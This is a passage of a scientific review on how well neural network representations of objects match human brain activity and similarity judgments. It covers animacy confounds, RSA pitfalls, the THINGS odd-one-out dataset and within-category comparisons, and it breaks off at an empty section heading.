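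In a second experiment, Rice and colleagues showed another 20 people photographs of six famous men. Similarity in GIST image statistics correlated with similarity in brain activity at 0.44, but the correlation fell to −0.03 without the comparisons of each face with itself. GIST therefore did not predict which two different faces would produce similar activity.

Two later experiments give opposite impressions of how much these properties explain. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) used images of round and elongated animals and tools with comparable GIST statistics and still found robust category-selective responses. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) distorted pictures of animals and objects, leaving only local texture and coarse form, without clear contours or three-dimensional shape. People could no longer tell what each picture showed, but the distorted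 pictures produced the same large-scale division between animate and inanimate in the brain as the originals, according to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*.

The result with distorted pictures does not prove that the brain's division is purely visual. People could not identify the particular animal or object, but they may still have had some sense of its broad kind. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites evidence that people can tell animals from inanimate objects better than chance when only some low-level and mid-level features remain. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* also found distinct responses to scrambled images from different categories, but they did not last as long as responses to intact images. Visual properties may be enough to start a category-specific response but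 not to sustain it.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys gave stronger evidence for the importance of appearance. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, recorded 94 neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys viewing 213 grey pictures of natural and manufactured objects. A clustering algorithm grouped pictures that produced similar activity. About 40% of the items in each of the two largest groups were animate. These shares should have differed if the main division in IT were between animate and inanimate things.

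The objects in the two groups differed in area. Every picture had the same overall diameter, but a face or a ball fills more of that space than an ant or a guitar. More than 60% of the items in one group had a large area, compared with about 20% in the other. Faces clustered together, but within a larger cluster of round things that included a cup, a ball and an urchin.

Baldassi and colleagues then compared the clusters with three ways of sorting the pictures: by meaning, by shape and by low-level properties. To sort by shape, they used the output of a computer model of vision. Shape or low-level properties explained most of the clusters, and meaning was needed only for a few, such as birds and four-limbed animals. These results conflict with earlier recordings from monkeys, which showed a clear division between animate and inanimate things. The conflict may arise partly because Baldassi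 and colleagues sampled neurons from a smaller area of cortex than one of the earlier studies did. But it also suggests that the division depends on which pictures the monkeys see.

### Snakes and ropes

Proklova and colleagues used objects whose shapes did not reveal their category. They chose 16 objects in four sets, and the objects in each set had roughly the same shape. Each set had two animals and two inanimate objects, with a snake matched to a rope, for example. They used four grey photographs of each object, all matched for brightness and contrast.

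To measure how alike the objects look, Proklova and colleagues asked a separate group of people to find one odd picture among 15 identical ones. The search takes longer when the odd picture resembles the others, so the inverse of the search time measures visual dissimilarity. By this measure, an animal looked as much like the inanimate objects in its shape set as like the other animal. The researchers repeated the task with outlines alone and with patches of texture alone. Outline and texture dissimilarity together predicted overall visual dissimilarity almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, with outline weighted three times as heavily as texture.

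They then scanned 18 people, excluded one who had moved too much, and modelled the dissimilarity between the brain's responses to each pair of objects as

$$d_{ij}=\beta_v v_{ij}+\beta_c C_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the visual dissimilarity, $C_{ij}$ is again 1 for a pair that crosses the category line, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. If category matters only because animals look different from objects, $\beta_c$ should be zero once $v_{ij}$ is in the model. The calculation works only because the stimuli separate the two properties. With images in which every animal looks different from every object, $v_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ rise and fall together, and the data cannot say which one deserves the weight.

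Visual dissimilarity predicted activity across about 52 cubic centimetres of cortex, from the earliest visual areas to the temporal lobe. Category made a separate contribution in about 8 cubic centimetres, towards the front of the visual system. Most of this contribution remained when Proklova and colleagues entered outline and texture as separate predictors. Regions that respond more strongly to animals or to objects also did so for six of the eight matched pairs. The difference between a ladybug and a computer mouse narrowly missed significance, and there was no difference between a snail and a bun. The researchers speculate that people often see empty snail shells and so treat them as objects.

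Small visual cues could still explain part of the category effect. For example, a snake has eyes, unlike a rope, and this detail might affect brain activity without speeding up a search. But the experiment makes it unlikely that overall shape or texture accounts for the whole division. Grootswagers and Robinson list other controlled experiments, including one from 2016 in which Bracci and Op de Beeck examined shape and category in two visual pathways. Both properties contributed to activity in both pathways, but shape mattered more at the back of the brain and category mattered more towards the front.

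The same design gave a different result with MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head and shows the timing of brain activity well but its location poorly. *MEG sensor patterns reflect perceptual but not categorical similarity* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2019) again used matched objects such as a snake and a rope. In *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain*, Proklova (2017) reports that no category information remained in the MEG patterns after she removed the contribution of visual properties, and concludes that MEG is less sensitive than fMRI scanning to category information that does not depend on shape. However, *Shape-independent object category responses revealed by MEG and fMRI decoding* (Kaiser, Azzalini and Peelen, 2016) reported such information with both methods.

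A network's score on ordinary photographs combines these effects. Outline and texture predict activity in far more of the visual cortex than category alone does, so a network could match much of that cortex through outline and texture alone. Only stimuli like the snake and the rope would show whether the network also captures the smaller effect of category. Simpler properties such as brightness and contrast are less of a concern, at least for the higher visual areas, because training on them did not help Mehta and Bonner's networks match those areas.

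### Mugs shaped like cows

Snakes and ropes look alike but belong to different categories. Objects made to look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, also separate appearance from category. Bracci and colleagues introduced such lookalikes into brain research in 2019. People easily recognise the mug as a mug, but when they judge similarity they place lookalikes somewhere between animals and ordinary objects. Their ventral temporal cortex, which overlaps with what other studies call human IT, represents lookalikes much as it represents animals. Networks trained to recognise objects instead group lookalikes with ordinary objects.

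This disagreement does not appear in a set of only ordinary animals and objects, because the brain and the networks divide such a set in the same way. It also complicates the idea that the brain represents meaning while networks rely on appearance, because here the brain's response follows the mug's appearance, while the network groups the mug by what it is.

In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) used scalp electrodes to track brain responses over time. The earliest responses to lookalikes closely resembled the responses to animals. Signals reflecting the lookalikes' true identity as objects were weaker and came later. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in the first pass of activity through the visual system, and that the lack of feedback connections in most networks therefore does not explain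 why those networks fail to show the bias.

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, looked for the source of the bias by retraining AlexNet's last two layers on different tasks. They tested each version on 99 pictures, 33 each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects. They then correlated each version's dissimilarity matrix with two ideal matrices, one that groups lookalikes with animals and one that groups them with objects.

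| Training | Lookalikes as animals | Lookalikes as objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1,000 categories | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Animals and lookalikes against objects | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Animals against objects and lookalikes | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Animate against inanimate, no lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Faces, bodies and objects, no lookalikes | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Only the network trained to classify lookalikes as animals showed the brain's bias. It also matched the front part of the ventral temporal cortex best, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the original network and 0.11 for the network trained on the opposite rule. Duyck and colleagues also tested other differences between people and networks, including a preference for shape over texture, more natural categories, recurrent connections and training informed by language, but none produced the bias. They suggest that people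 acquire it because they often encounter toys and other objects that represent animals, and learn to treat them as animal-like.

This experiment shows that training can produce the bias, but not that the human bias arises in the same way, because the researchers trained the successful network to give the answer they were looking for. The retrained networks also had only two outputs, so the matrix from the last layer shows little more than which pictures each network put in the same class. The effects in the previous layer were similar but smaller.

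The network trained to separate animate from inanimate things is the most relevant to similarity scores, because this training should strengthen the broad contrast that raises scores on mixed sets. Yet the training moved the lookalikes further from the animals and closer to the objects, which made the network's pattern less like the brain's. The average distance between lookalikes and ordinary objects fell from 0.77 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is the average for all pairs. A network can therefore separate animals from objects more strongly while relying on different features than the brain does.

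### High scores from unrelated features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They built pairs of systems known to use different features, then measured how similar the systems appear under RSA.

Their simplest case has four kinds of object: birds, dogs, airplanes and bicycles. Each object is a point in an imaginary space with two features. Two systems transform these points, and a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs after the transformation, describes each one. The first system has a radial-basis kernel and the second a cosine kernel:

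$$k_1(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\qquad k_2(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The first depends only on the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with that distance. The second depends only on the angle between them, measured at the origin. The first transformation sends each point into a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the second moves it along a line from the origin onto a circle.

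Dujmović and colleagues drew two sets of 100 objects, one of birds and bicycles and the other of dogs and airplanes. The centres of the clusters show what happens to each kernel:

| Set | Centres of the two clusters | Distance between centres | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dogs and airplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

The birds and the bicycles are far apart and lie in different directions. Both systems therefore treat two birds as similar and a bird and a bicycle as different, and their matrices correlate highly. The dogs and the airplanes are just as far apart, but their centres lie in the same direction. The first system still separates the clusters, while the second treats their centres as identical, so the correlation between the matrices is low.

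Dujmović and colleagues call the high score on birds and bicycles a mimic effect, because the stimuli make two systems with different features appear alike. They call the change in score between the two sets a modulation effect, because the score for the same two systems depends on the choice of stimuli. Both sets contain one animate and one inanimate category, so a researcher who described the sets only by their categories would have no reason to expect different scores.

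The mimic effect requires what Dujmović and colleagues call a second-order confound. An ordinary confound only has to differ between categories, but in a second-order confound, categories that are close together in one property must also be close together in the other. In their example, one system responds to how shiny objects are and another to their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither, so the two systems can have nearly the same matrix of distances between categories.

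To produce the effect in full-sized networks, Dujmović and colleagues took photographs in ten categories and added to each a single coloured pixel whose position showed the category. A network trained on these pictures classified them perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel, so it had learned almost nothing else. The researchers then chose pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the categories in a normally trained network. The pixel network's similarity score with the normal network then approached the noise ceiling. Positions without this relation gave much lower scores.

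Dujmović and colleagues obtained the same result with brain data. They used recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. They placed a 5 × 5 pixel patch on each image according to the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

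In these experiments, the researchers copied the pattern of distances from the system they wanted to match. A real confound would be unlikely to follow that pattern so closely, so their last experiment used only the hierarchy of categories. It returned to the 92 photographs and the human IT data, with a network trained on 818 similar images in six categories. The pixels for animate images were close together and far from those for inanimate images, and the pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. This network matched human IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. When the researchers placed the pixels at random, the score fell significantly.

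The result agrees with Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's finding that a single number separating animate from inanimate images matched human IT as well as a whole layer of AlexNet did. It also shows that such a number can come from a feature unrelated to animals. Colour, texture and shape may all follow the same hierarchy in natural images, since a dog usually looks more like a cat than like a ship.

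These experiments do not show that such a confound explains any published score. The monkeys and the people saw the original images, while the networks saw versions with an added patch or pixel. On the original images, the networks that relied on the added feature had low scores, so an ordinary comparison would have detected them. The argument matters for features already in the photographs, where both systems see the same images and the researcher does not know what to remove. Dujmović and colleagues call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable", but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether existing data contain these confounds. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such confounds "likely exist". Finding one would require changing the images and measuring the scores again.

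### Can a confound be part of the category?

Any system that recognises animals from photographs has to use visual features, and the useful ones are those that animals tend to have. Calling these properties confounds, however, assumes that a category is separate from its appearance. Proklova and colleagues accept that some visible difference must allow people to tell a snake from a rope, and they describe mid-level features that make it possible to detect animals quickly in natural scenes. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* discusses one hypothesis that the brain separates animate from inanimate things because this makes the category easy to read out, which may have helped our ancestors notice animals. On this view, the brain represents the category through the features that predict it in nature.

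This reply works only when both systems use the same features. If a network and a person both recognise animals by their limbs and curved outlines, their agreement is real, even if it concerns appearance. But the two may use different features that happen to coincide in the stimulus set, as the distance and the angle do for birds and bicycles. This seems to happen in practice, because brains and networks agree on ordinary animals and objects but disagree about lookalikes such as the cow-shaped mug.

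Studies of people blind from birth, cited by Proklova and colleagues, also suggest that the brain's division does not depend entirely on visual features. The ventral temporal cortex of blind people is organised very similarly to that of sighted people. For example, hearing the names of large objects activates the same part of it in both groups. However, this cortex can also extract shape from touch and sound, so the organisation could still reflect the shapes of things. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* fitted networks to brain responses without specifying any categories, and some units became selective for particular categories. The paper takes this as evidence that the regions respond to the category itself and not only to correlated low-level features. But a network fitted to responses from a set of images will also learn any confound in those images that predicts the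 responses.

Another reply, which Dujmović and colleagues discuss, defends the geometry itself. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen argue that a later stage of processing can respond to the arrangement of the points regardless of how the neurons produce it. If birds lie far from bicycles in two systems, the next stage can separate them in both, whatever features led to that arrangement. Some philosophers go further and hold that the relations among a system's internal states give those states their meaning. On this view, two systems with the same geometry have similar representations by definition.

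Dujmović and colleagues agree that geometry is useful for studying what later stages can read out. They object that it discards the information most psychologists want, such as whether a system identifies objects by shape or shine. The modulation effect is also a problem for someone who cares only about geometry, because two systems can have the same geometry on one set of stimuli and different geometries on another. In the cosine system, a simple readout can separate birds from bicycles almost perfectly, but the same readout would do little better than chance on dogs and airplanes because their centres lie in the same direction.

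## What do millions of odd-one-out judgments settle?

The experiments on confounds used small sets of stimuli that researchers had picked for a purpose. Sampling objects by a fixed procedure and collecting a very large number of judgments about them should reduce the influence of any one choice. A team at the US National Institute of Mental Health took this approach with THINGS, the database that supplied the human judgments in Mehta and Bonner's study.

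### From 40,000 words to 1,854 objects

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, started from a list of about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions. Other researchers had already asked people to rate each one from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Hebart and colleagues narrowed the list in four steps:

1. Keep the nouns with a concreteness rating of at least 4. This left 8,671.
2. Remove unsuitable words by hand, such as places ("garden"), people's roles ("doctor"), imaginary beings ("dragon") and objects that carry text ("newspaper"). This left 3,397.
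3. Look up each word's meanings in WordNet, merge synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa", and split words with two meanings, such as "bat". This left 3,228 concepts.
4. Show at least ten people a photograph of each concept and ask them to name it. Dropping concepts that people did not name as expected left 1,854.

The researchers then gathered at least 12 photographs of each object on a natural background, 26,107 in all.

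Of the 1,374 concepts that failed the naming test, 706 failed because people used a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. The test therefore removed many specific kinds of thing with close neighbours in the same category, which could have shown where a network and a person agree about the broad category but disagree about finer distinctions.

The sampling also reduced the share of animate objects. Only about 11% of the 1,854 objects are animate, even counting people and body parts, which surprised Hebart and colleagues. In the older set of 92 photographs, about half the objects are animate. With an 11/89 split, about 20% of pairs combine an animate and an inanimate object, and Var(*C*) is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for an even split. If the gap between the category averages is twice the noise, two systems that share only this division have an expected correlation of 0.39 with the 11/89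 split and 0.50 with an even one.

However, about 33% of the objects are natural and 67% artificial. About 44% of pairs therefore contain one of each, which gives a Var(*C*) of 0.247, almost the maximum. A network that separates natural from artificial things gains nearly as much on THINGS as it would on a set designed to favour that distinction. This may help explain why the network that Mehta and Bonner trained only on that distinction did so well on the THINGS judgments.

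### 4.70 million choices

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The task used one photograph for each of the 1,854 concepts.

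The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the dataset contains fewer than one in 200 of them. To estimate the similarity of every pair from these choices, Hebart and colleagues fitted a sparse embedding, which gives each object a score of zero or more on a small number of dimensions. Most scores are close to zero. Two objects count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the similarities predict people's choices. Hebart and colleagues did not specify the dimensions in advance, but most are easy to interpret. Some are about meaning, such as "animal-related", and others are about appearance, such as "colourful".

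An earlier release, with 1.46 million choices, gave 49 dimensions. The researchers fitted the model to parts of that release and estimated that about 4.5 to 5 million choices would give 66 or 67. The full dataset gave 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had mixed "plant-related" with "green".

The 66-dimensional embedding, built from the larger dataset, predicts 64.1% of choices, slightly fewer than the older one's 64.6%. But when Hebart and colleagues used both embeddings to predict similarity ratings that other researchers had collected within single categories, such as animals or vehicles, the new one did better on seven of the eight sets of ratings. A model of human similarity can therefore become more accurate within categories even if its accuracy on random triplets stays the same or falls slightly.

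### How far people agree with one another

To estimate the noise ceiling, researchers had about 30 people judge each of the same 1,000 triplets. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) computed the ceiling from these data by leaving out one person at a time and checking whether the most common answer among the others matched that person's answer. It matched 67.8% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the useful range of the scale is only about 34 percentage points. The embedding covers about nine tenths of that range.

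People are much more consistent with themselves than with each other. When the same person judged the same triplet twice, the two answers matched 86.3% of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials after the first and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the disagreement between people reflects stable differences in how they see the objects rather than carelessness. A network that reached 67.8% would match the group's consensus but could still be a poor model of any particular member.

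### Scoring a network on a triplet

A network's predicted odd one out is the item outside its most similar pair. Avitan and Golan write the probabilistic version of this rule, for items *a*, *b* and *c*, as the softmax formula:

$$P(a\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

Here $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of *b* and *c*, found by multiplying their two lists of activations entry by entry and adding up the products. The temperature *T* controls how decisive the predictions are. Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a car. The probability that the car is the odd one out is 0.79 with *T* = 1 and 0.58 with *T* = 2. The car remains the most likely answer at any temperature, so *T* does not affect the share of choices that the network gets right.

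Researchers apply this rule in two ways. Zero-shot evaluation uses the network's activations as they are. Linear probing first multiplies them by a matrix **W**, fitted to human choices, which can stretch, shrink and mix the network's features. If **X** holds the activations for all the images, the similarities become

$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

For a layer of 1,024 units, a diagonal **W** has 1,024 adjustable weights, one for each unit, and a full **W** has more than a million.

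Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues applied both methods to THINGS in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023). As Avitan and Golan recount, linear probing predicted people's choices substantially better than zero-shot evaluation. One of the two best networks had learned to match images with text, and the other had learned to classify images.

Avitan and Golan followed the same approach with 20 networks and tested each one on photographs left out of the fitting. These are the percentages of human choices that some of them predicted:

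| Network | Training | Zero-shot | One weight per unit | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Classifying images | 54 | 56 | 59 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | Matching images with text | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying images | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Meta CLIP, large | Matching images with text | 44 | 49 | 56 |
| DINOv2, large | Images without labels | 41 | 53 | 56 |
| Meta SimCLR, large | Images without labels | 39 | 51 | 57 |
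| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Classifying images | 37 | 40 | 51 |
| Average of all 20 | | 43 | 49 | 55 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of its score. DINOv2, with about 304 million parameters, scored 41% without fitting, while DenseNet201, with 20 million, scored 43%. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from earlier research on brains and behaviour, in which training data and task often mattered more than architecture or scale.

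Comparing the two Meta networks is more controlled because they share a design and a set of training images. Without fitting, the one that also learned from text scored 5 points higher. With a full matrix, the network trained on images alone scored slightly higher. Training with text may therefore have changed how much each feature counts towards similarity more than it changed which features the network learned. The same question arises for Mehta and Bonner's coarse networks.

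Linear probing raises the scores but makes them harder to interpret, because the fitted matrix contains information about people that the network did not learn. Avitan and Golan describe several networks as near the ceiling when fitted with a full matrix, and none was significantly better than all the others. In more than a fifth of simulations where one of the networks had produced the "human" answers, this method failed to identify that network, even with millions of trials. The zero-shot scores are better evidence of what a network learned without human judgments, and most are in the lower half of the range between guessing and the ceiling.

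### What is in a random triplet?

The odd-one-out task can compare things as alike as two birds, but a random triplet seldom does. If the objects fall into ten equal categories, all three items come from the same category in 1% of random triplets (1/10 × 1/10), and exactly two share a category in 27% (3 × 1/10 × 9/10). In the other 72%, every item comes from a different category.

Suppose that people always pick the item from the odd category when there is one. A model that knows the ten categories and nothing else will be right on all of those trials and will have to guess on the rest:

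$$0.27+\frac{0.73}{3}\approx 0.51$$

This is an idealisation, since real categories differ in size, some are more alike than others, and people do not always choose by category. If people picked the item from the odd category on only 80% of those trials, the model would be right 46% of the time.

The published scores are close to these figures. Only one of the 20 networks, ViT-L/16, exceeded 51% without fitting. With a full matrix, 18 of the 20 did, but the best was only about 8 points higher. A network could therefore reach these scores without agreeing with people about the items within a category. The networks may still capture more than category differences, because a network might miss some of the easy trials and make up for them on harder ones.

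Scores above 51% do not require it either, because even broader divisions can settle many of the triplets that span three categories. Given a dog, an apple and a hammer, people may pick the hammer because the other two are natural. With 33% natural and 67% artificial objects, about 66% of random triplets contain two of one kind and one of the other. If people always picked the object that differed in this way, a model that used only this distinction would be right 78% of the time. That is above the noise ceiling, so people must not always follow this rule, but they could follow it often enough for a network to gain several points. The same explanation could apply to the embedding's 64%, although its dimensions for things such as desserts show that it also contains finer information.

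In the ten-category example, agreement within categories has almost no effect on overall accuracy because only 1% of the triplets test it directly. If a network went from guessing on these triplets to matching the noise ceiling, its overall accuracy would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the difference in accuracy between the old and new embeddings.

The real categories are narrower. In 2019, Hebart and colleagues asked people to sort the concepts and found 27 categories with at least 15 members, from 137 foods and 95 animals down to 15 drinks. These categories hold about half of the concepts. Given their sizes, about 4% of random triplets have exactly two items from one category. Fewer than 0.1% have all three from one category, or about 3,000 triplets in 4.70 million random trials.

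The embedding's estimate of how alike two birds are therefore comes mostly from trials in which the third item was not a bird. These trials give some information, because if people group a parrot with a flower more often than they group a crow with one, the two birds must differ in some way that matters to people. But Born and colleagues found that the surrounding items can change which things people treat as similar, so people may use different features when they compare three birds. Judgments collected separately at several levels of detail can test whether they do.

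### Which dimensions do networks share?

Some researchers have asked which properties produce the agreement between networks and people, rather than how often a network predicts the right answer. An earlier study led by Florian Mahner, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), broke the representations of a few networks into dimensions like those of the human embedding. Mahner and colleagues report that visual properties dominated the networks' dimensions and that meaning had a smaller role.

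In the 2026 study, Mahner and colleagues extended this method to 162 vision models and looked for dimensions that recur across them. They used 12 photographs of each THINGS concept, 22,248 in all, and followed these steps:

1. For each model, compute the similarity of every pair of photographs from the activations in the layer just before the output.
2. Approximate this table of similarities by $WW^{\top}$, where *W* gives each photograph a score of zero or more on 50 dimensions.
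3. For every pair of models, match their dimensions one to one so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement between two dimensions is the square of the cosine between their lists of scores.
4. Average each dimension's agreement over the other 161 models and correct for the agreement expected by chance. The result is the dimension's universality.

A universality score of 1 would mean that the same dimension appears in every model. The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. Repeating the procedure on the same model typically gives an agreement of only about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of what was possible. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and ones that hardly appeared in other models.

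To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the pictures had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They described 80% of the most universal dimensions as being about a kind of object, alone or together with a visual property. Vision models are therefore most alike in the dimensions that people can name, such as "animals" or "food".

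These dimensions also predicted human choices better. When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half by how universal they were, the more universal half predicted 42% of odd-one-out choices and the less universal half 37%. Models with more universal dimensions overall also predicted the choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. The researchers also examined nine models that others had trained further on human similarity judgments. This training made the dimensions of eight of them more universal.

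These results support the idea that networks and people find some of the same structure in photographs. They are also some evidence for the platonic hypothesis, since neither a model's size nor its accuracy at classifying images predicted how universal its dimensions were, and the four types of architecture did not differ significantly. But the finding about size and accuracy does not support the hypothesis's claim that larger and more capable models are more alike. The convergence is also far from complete, because less universal dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as more universal ones did. A large part of what makes two photographs similar for one model is therefore specific to that model.

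The shared dimensions may still be broad ones. Mahner and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each dimension's scores lies between concepts and how much between photographs of the same concept. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between concepts. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same concept. The shared dimensions therefore depend less on viewpoint, lighting and the particular photograph. But a dimension that scored every animal high and everything else zero would vary only between concepts, and it would not distinguish a dog from a cat. The links between universality and human choices remained after the researchers controlled for this measure, but the measure does not separate broad distinctions from narrow ones, so the control cannot show which kind the networks share with people.

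Changing the images had little effect on which models had the most universal dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, the new ranking of models correlated with the original at 0.81. But ObjectNet still contains everyday objects, so the researchers propose testing complex scenes and images of little interest to people next.

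### Objects that the database leaves out

THINGS is much less open to the complaint that researchers chose their stimuli by hand. A published procedure determined most of the selection, and the 1,854 objects form 1.7 million pairs, compared with 4,186 for the 92 photographs. But the sample still represents only objects that speakers of American English can recognise in a photograph and name. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may bias how often different kinds of object appear.

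Using one photograph per concept creates another uncertainty. A person shown a picture of a dog judges a particular dog, with its colour, pose and background, and another photograph might lead to a different choice. More judgments of the same picture make the estimate for that picture more precise but do not show how much the results would change with a different one. Researchers could test this with the 12 or more photographs per concept in the wider database, but the main odd-one-out task did not use them.

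Every item had to be concrete and easy to photograph, which also excludes most of the concepts that matter for alignment. The database has no entries for "justice", "harm" or "consent", and its rules also excluded people's roles and relationships. A network's score on THINGS is therefore evidence about how it represents visible objects. Testing whether it represents human values the way people do would require different stimuli.

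## Do networks agree with people inside a single category?

Fewer than one in a thousand THINGS triplets contain three objects from the same category, so the millions of choices hardly test whether networks and people agree about which birds, or which chairs, are alike. Smaller studies have tested this by asking people to compare items from one category at a time. In these studies, networks agree with people, but usually less than the human data would allow.

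### One domain at a time

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) collected 120 photographs for each of five domains: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables. A sixth set, called "various", mixed different kinds of object. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and ten people rated each pair.

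The researchers compared the average ratings with the similarities in several networks. VGG, a network from 2014 that had learned to classify images, did best on all six sets. They first used its features as they were. They then fitted one weight per feature to the ratings and tested the result on pairs left out of the fitting. Because the pictures in those pairs could still have appeared in other pairs during fitting, they also ran a stricter test in which the pictures themselves were new. The table gives the reliability of the human ratings and the shares of their variance that VGG explained ($R^2$, the square of the correlation):

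| Set | Human reliability | Unfitted | Fitted, new pairs | Fitted, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Unfitted VGG matched people better on animals and on automobiles than on the mixed set of various objects, so restricting a set to one domain does not always lower the score.

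One possible reason is that a domain can contain broad groups. The animal pictures included primates, other four-legged animals and sea creatures. When Peterson and colleagues plotted the human ratings, the animals formed tight clusters, arranged much like a family tree of species. VGG's similarities showed these clusters only after fitting. Some of the improvement from fitting may therefore come from broad divisions among animals rather than finer agreement about, say, which monkeys look alike.

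The fitted similarities also predicted behaviour in a different task. The researchers divided 120 new pictures from each set into two, three or four groups, using either the fitted or the unfitted similarities. People then learned by trial and error which group each picture belonged to. They were more accurate with the groups based on fitted similarities, so the fitted weights had captured something about how people see new pictures. But broad groups are easy to learn, so this result does not show whether the agreement extends to finer distinctions.

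Craig Sanders and Robert Nosofsky studied a narrower domain, rocks. According to *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019), they used 360 pictures and an eight-dimensional similarity space. They took a network already trained on other images, replaced its top layers and trained it to predict each rock's position in that space. This method tests whether a network can learn the distinctions people make among rocks, but not whether its similarities matched people's before that training.

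### Why a lower score can come from the human data

A lower correlation within a category does not necessarily mean that a network represents the category less well. Human ratings contain signal, the real differences in similarity between pairs, and noise, which would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that is signal:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}$$

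A network that matched the signal perfectly would still not predict the noise in the ratings, so its correlation with them would equal the square root of their reliability. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose a mixed set has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Its reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.80, and the ceiling is about 0.89. Pairs from a single category vary less in similarity, because none of them combines, say, a bird with a hammer. If the signal variance within a category is only 0.2 and people's ratings are as noisy as before, the reliability falls to 0.2/0.45, or 0.44, and the ceiling falls to about 0.67.

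A network whose similarities correlate with the signal at 0.7 in both sets would score about 0.63 on the mixed set and 0.47 within the category. Collecting five times as many ratings per pair within the category would remove this difference, because the noise variance of the average would fall to 0.05 and the reliability would return to 0.80.

Peterson and colleagues report the reliability for each domain, which makes this check possible. Because $R^2$ is a squared correlation, its ceiling is the reliability itself. The reported reliabilities are only approximate ceilings, however, because the fitted scores for furniture and for the various objects slightly exceed them.

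Noise in the ratings explains part of the difference between domains. Unfitted VGG explained less than half as much variance for fruits as for animals, but the fruit ratings were also much less reliable. As a share of the reliability, its scores were 47% for fruits and 64% for animals. Noise does not explain the low score for furniture, which was only 29% of the reliability. Even after fitting, VGG's scores on new pictures fell short of the reliability in all five domains, ranging from 54% to 82% of it.

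### Judgments at three levels of detail

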